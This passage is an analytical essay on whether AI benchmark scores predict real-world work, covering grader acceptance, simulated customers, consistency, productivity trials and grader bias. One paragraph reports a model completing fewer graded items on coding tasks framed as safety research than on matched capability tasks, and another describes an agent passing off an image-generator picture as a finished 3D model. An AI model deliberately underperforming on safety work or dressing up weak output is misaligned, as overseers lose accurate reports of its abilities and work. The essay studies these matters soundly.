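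Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict GDPval scores from other tests. According to Zhu, they wrote benchmarks for particular occupations and compared them one by one with general benchmarks, using the rankings of ten models. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted the GDPval ranking at least as well as the general ones. This is plausible, since a test about a job should predict work in that job better than a general test does. But with ten models, each correlation is very imprecise, and a comparison between two of them is hardly more precise. GDPval is also a benchmark, so the study shows at most that one benchmark predicts another, as many do.

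### When automatic graders accept work that people would reject

Software is the easiest field in which to compare a benchmark with an outside judgement, because projects already have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, a model receives a report of a real fault in an open-source program and writes a fix, which is scored automatically using the program's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review nearly 300 fixes by AI agents. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

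A score of 60 per cent would then mean that about 30 per cent of the fixes were ready to use. If half of every model's passing fixes were unusable, the benchmark would still rank the models correctly, and a buyer could halve the scores. But that share may vary, and it could easily be larger for a model whose developer trained it to pass tests. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected usually reads the comments and tries again. The study therefore shows that passing the tests is not enough, but it does not show that the agents were unable to produce acceptable code. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

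Faulty scoring can produce a larger gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance. *Measurement Without Validity* describes an airline-booking benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks.

Many benchmarks for AI customer service agents use a second AI model to play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rates changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, but better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also unusually polite and asked more questions. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, so even an accurate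 average would mislead a company whose mix of customers differs from the benchmark's.

### Right once or right every time

A model that can do a task may still get it wrong sometimes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

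On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when Kelly and colleagues required consistency. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit only if it answers all four versions of a question correctly four times each. The exam therefore checks two kinds of reliability that *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes: whether a model gives the same answer to the same prompt, and whether its answer stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If a model's answers lack this stability, its score cannot predict its behaviour even on the same benchmark, let alone in real work.

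Small error rates add up in a job with many steps. Suppose that every step must be right, that the chance of success is the same for each, that the steps are independent and that nobody corrects a mistake. The chance of finishing the whole job is then

P = pⁿ

where p is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps.

| Success on one step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
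| 96% | 66% | 44% | 13% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |

On these assumptions, a model that looks nearly perfect on single questions would fail between about a fifth and a third of ten-step jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that such a model can fail most multi-step tasks. By this formula, it would do so once tasks reach 17 steps at 96 per cent accuracy per step, or 35 steps at 98 per cent.

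The figure of 86 per cent already combines 16 answers, so it does not belong in the table. If a job had ten kinds of step, each as varied as one family in the exam, the model would get all ten families completely right, 160 answers in all, about 22 per cent of the time (0.86 to the power of 10). A company that runs the same process every day might care more about this figure than about a single success.

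The exam's results show that the errors are far from independent. If a model had a 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right and the answers were independent, it would get all 16 right in only 61 per cent of families. The best five models did so in 86 per cent, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. An office may see almost no errors if its work avoids these weak areas, or the same error every day if it doesn't. A manager who knows only the average score can't tell which to expect.

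These calculations may also underestimate performance in ordinary work, because the questions are not a random sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, below the best models. At that rate, the formula gives people a 38 per cent chance of completing a ten-step job, yet most people complete such jobs every day.

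Part of the explanation must be that people notice and correct their mistakes. If a worker or a model that gets 97 per cent of steps right caught and corrected half of its errors, its chance of completing ten steps would rise from 74 to 86 per cent. The ability to check one's own work may matter as much as the error rate, and a test of single answers doesn't measure it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents are usually too optimistic about their own work, so it added the second agent as a critic.

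About 73 per cent of the wrong answers in the exam involved errors of visual perception, such as misjudging where something was or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with questions about text. Similar errors would spoil many projects in the Remote Labor Index, where an agent has to see that a wall is in the wrong place or that a ring has an extra prong. This may be one reason a model that does well with documents can do badly with floor plans.

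### Unclear goals, long jobs and effort

Benchmark tasks come with a complete brief, partly because graders need to know what counts as a good answer. A real client may ask for something "more modern", reject the first version and only then realize what they wanted. A good designer asks questions early and remembers the answers. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests these skills, so a system could be poor at them and still lead both rankings. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed the protocol for comparing AI systems with people on cognitive tasks, say that cognitive tests can help explain a system's failures but cannot replace trying the system in the workflow where a company plans to use it.

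Long jobs involve difficulties that a project's recorded hours do not capture. A person may spread 29 hours of freelance work over a month, during which prices change and the client goes on holiday. An agent in the Remote Labor Index gets all the files at the start and has at most a day to finish. Agents' success in the index varies little with how long the work took humans, but this is weak evidence of whether an agent could manage an account for a year.

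Effort can also differ between a test and a job. Tests of what people can do under observation don't always show what they usually do. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

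### What happens when people use AI

The results so far concern AI working alone. Most workers use AI as a tool, and its score when working alone may poorly predict how much it helps them. A designer may save a day by using an AI design with one serious flaw that takes ten minutes to fix, even though the Remote Labor Index counts that design as a failure. But a programmer may spend longer checking plausible AI-written code than they would have spent writing it.

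METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI affected real programming work. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether the programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

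Because the researchers assigned AI at random, differences between the tasks are unlikely to explain the result. But the participants were unusual in that they had often worked on the same program for years and had little to learn from a model about it. The result also shows that workers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a problem for any study that relies on surveys.

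METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). For programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18 per cent less time, with a 95 per cent interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Neither result is statistically significant. METR thinks both probably understate the benefit, because some programmers would no longer take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others did not submit the tasks for which they most wanted it.

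Studies of output reach very different conclusions depending on what they count. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per programmer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose work MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

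These findings are compatible, because a programmer told to double the number of changes can split one large change into two small ones. The steady rate of reversals is a good sign that the changes were not careless, but it does not show that anyone needed them.

The gap between coding and releases could also arise without any waste. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and reviewing, testing and deciding what to build take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180 per cent) and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77 of the original time. A team can then produce about 30 per cent more releases. Output rises much less than coding speed because most of the work is not coding, even though the AI codes as well as its score predicts. Downloads also depend on users, who do not have 30 per cent more time to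 try new programs.

People who trust benchmarks can fairly reply that real results have improved along with the scores. In METR's trials, the estimated effect of AI on comparable programmers changed from a loss of time to a probable gain within about a year, while coding benchmark scores were rising fast. Programmers' refusal to work without AI is also evidence that it is useful, although the first trial showed that they can be wrong about whether it helps them. A 30 per cent increase in releases is large by the standards of most new office technology. In the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in less than a year, and every newly tested model did better than all the older ones. Because so many measures of benchmark and work performance have risen together, benchmark scores probably predict performance at work at least partly.

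This is good evidence that a large difference in scores between old and new models corresponds to a real difference in usefulness. It doesn't help much in choosing between two models released in the same month, because general progress over time can make scores and usefulness rise together, just as it does with scores on different benchmarks. Harnesses have also improved, people have become more experienced at using them, and more money is spent on each task. Somebody choosing between two current models would need the results of both in similar jobs.

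### Who grades the work?

Most of these comparisons depend on people's judgement, as do studies of hiring tests, where supervisors' ratings can reflect a worker's looks or confidence. Graders of AI work have some advantages over supervisors, because they judge a finished product against the brief and have no personal relationship with its maker. GDPval's graders also don't know which product is the AI's, but graders for the Remote Labor Index know which is the professional's, so any prejudice against the other product could lower the automation rate.

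Attractive work can still mislead graders. For the bathroom project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. A grader has to open the three-dimensional model in the right program to see that the model itself is crude and misshapen.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do the same job as the human graders, and set its threshold so that it passed about 3 per cent of the work of four earlier systems, in line with the human verdicts. On two newer models, it passed far more work than the human graders did: 17.9 per cent against 6.25 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 per cent against 8.33 per cent for Opus 4.8. Read as the share of jobs done, its scores would overestimate the new models by a factor of two to three. The judge was thus biased in their favour, much as a test can be by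 Cleary's definition. It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it may be useful for tracking progress.

Human graders can also agree often by chance when almost all work fails. Scale Labs reports 94.4 per cent agreement on the automation rate, but hardly any work passed at the time. Two graders who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would agree on 94.2 per cent of them (0.97² + 0.03²), because they would both reject nearly everything. Human graders of GDPval agreed only about 71 per cent of the time, but roughly half the AI products won or tied, so random graders would have agreed much less often than in the Scale Labs case. The lower figure may therefore reflect more agreement beyond chance.

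Some statistical measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, but *Measurement Without Validity* found none in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. The papers were not a random sample, so the true proportion may differ. There is better evidence that the Remote Labor Index graders see real differences. They passed 38 of Fable 5's projects, many more than they would have if they had passed 3 per cent at random.

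Even perfectly consistent graders, like supervisors, may judge work without seeing its consequences. In the study of salespeople, ability scores predicted supervisors' ratings much better than they predicted sales. A grader can say that the AI's advertisement looks professional, but nobody knows whether it would have brought the tree-care company any customers, because the client had already received the human version and the AI's version was used only in the test.
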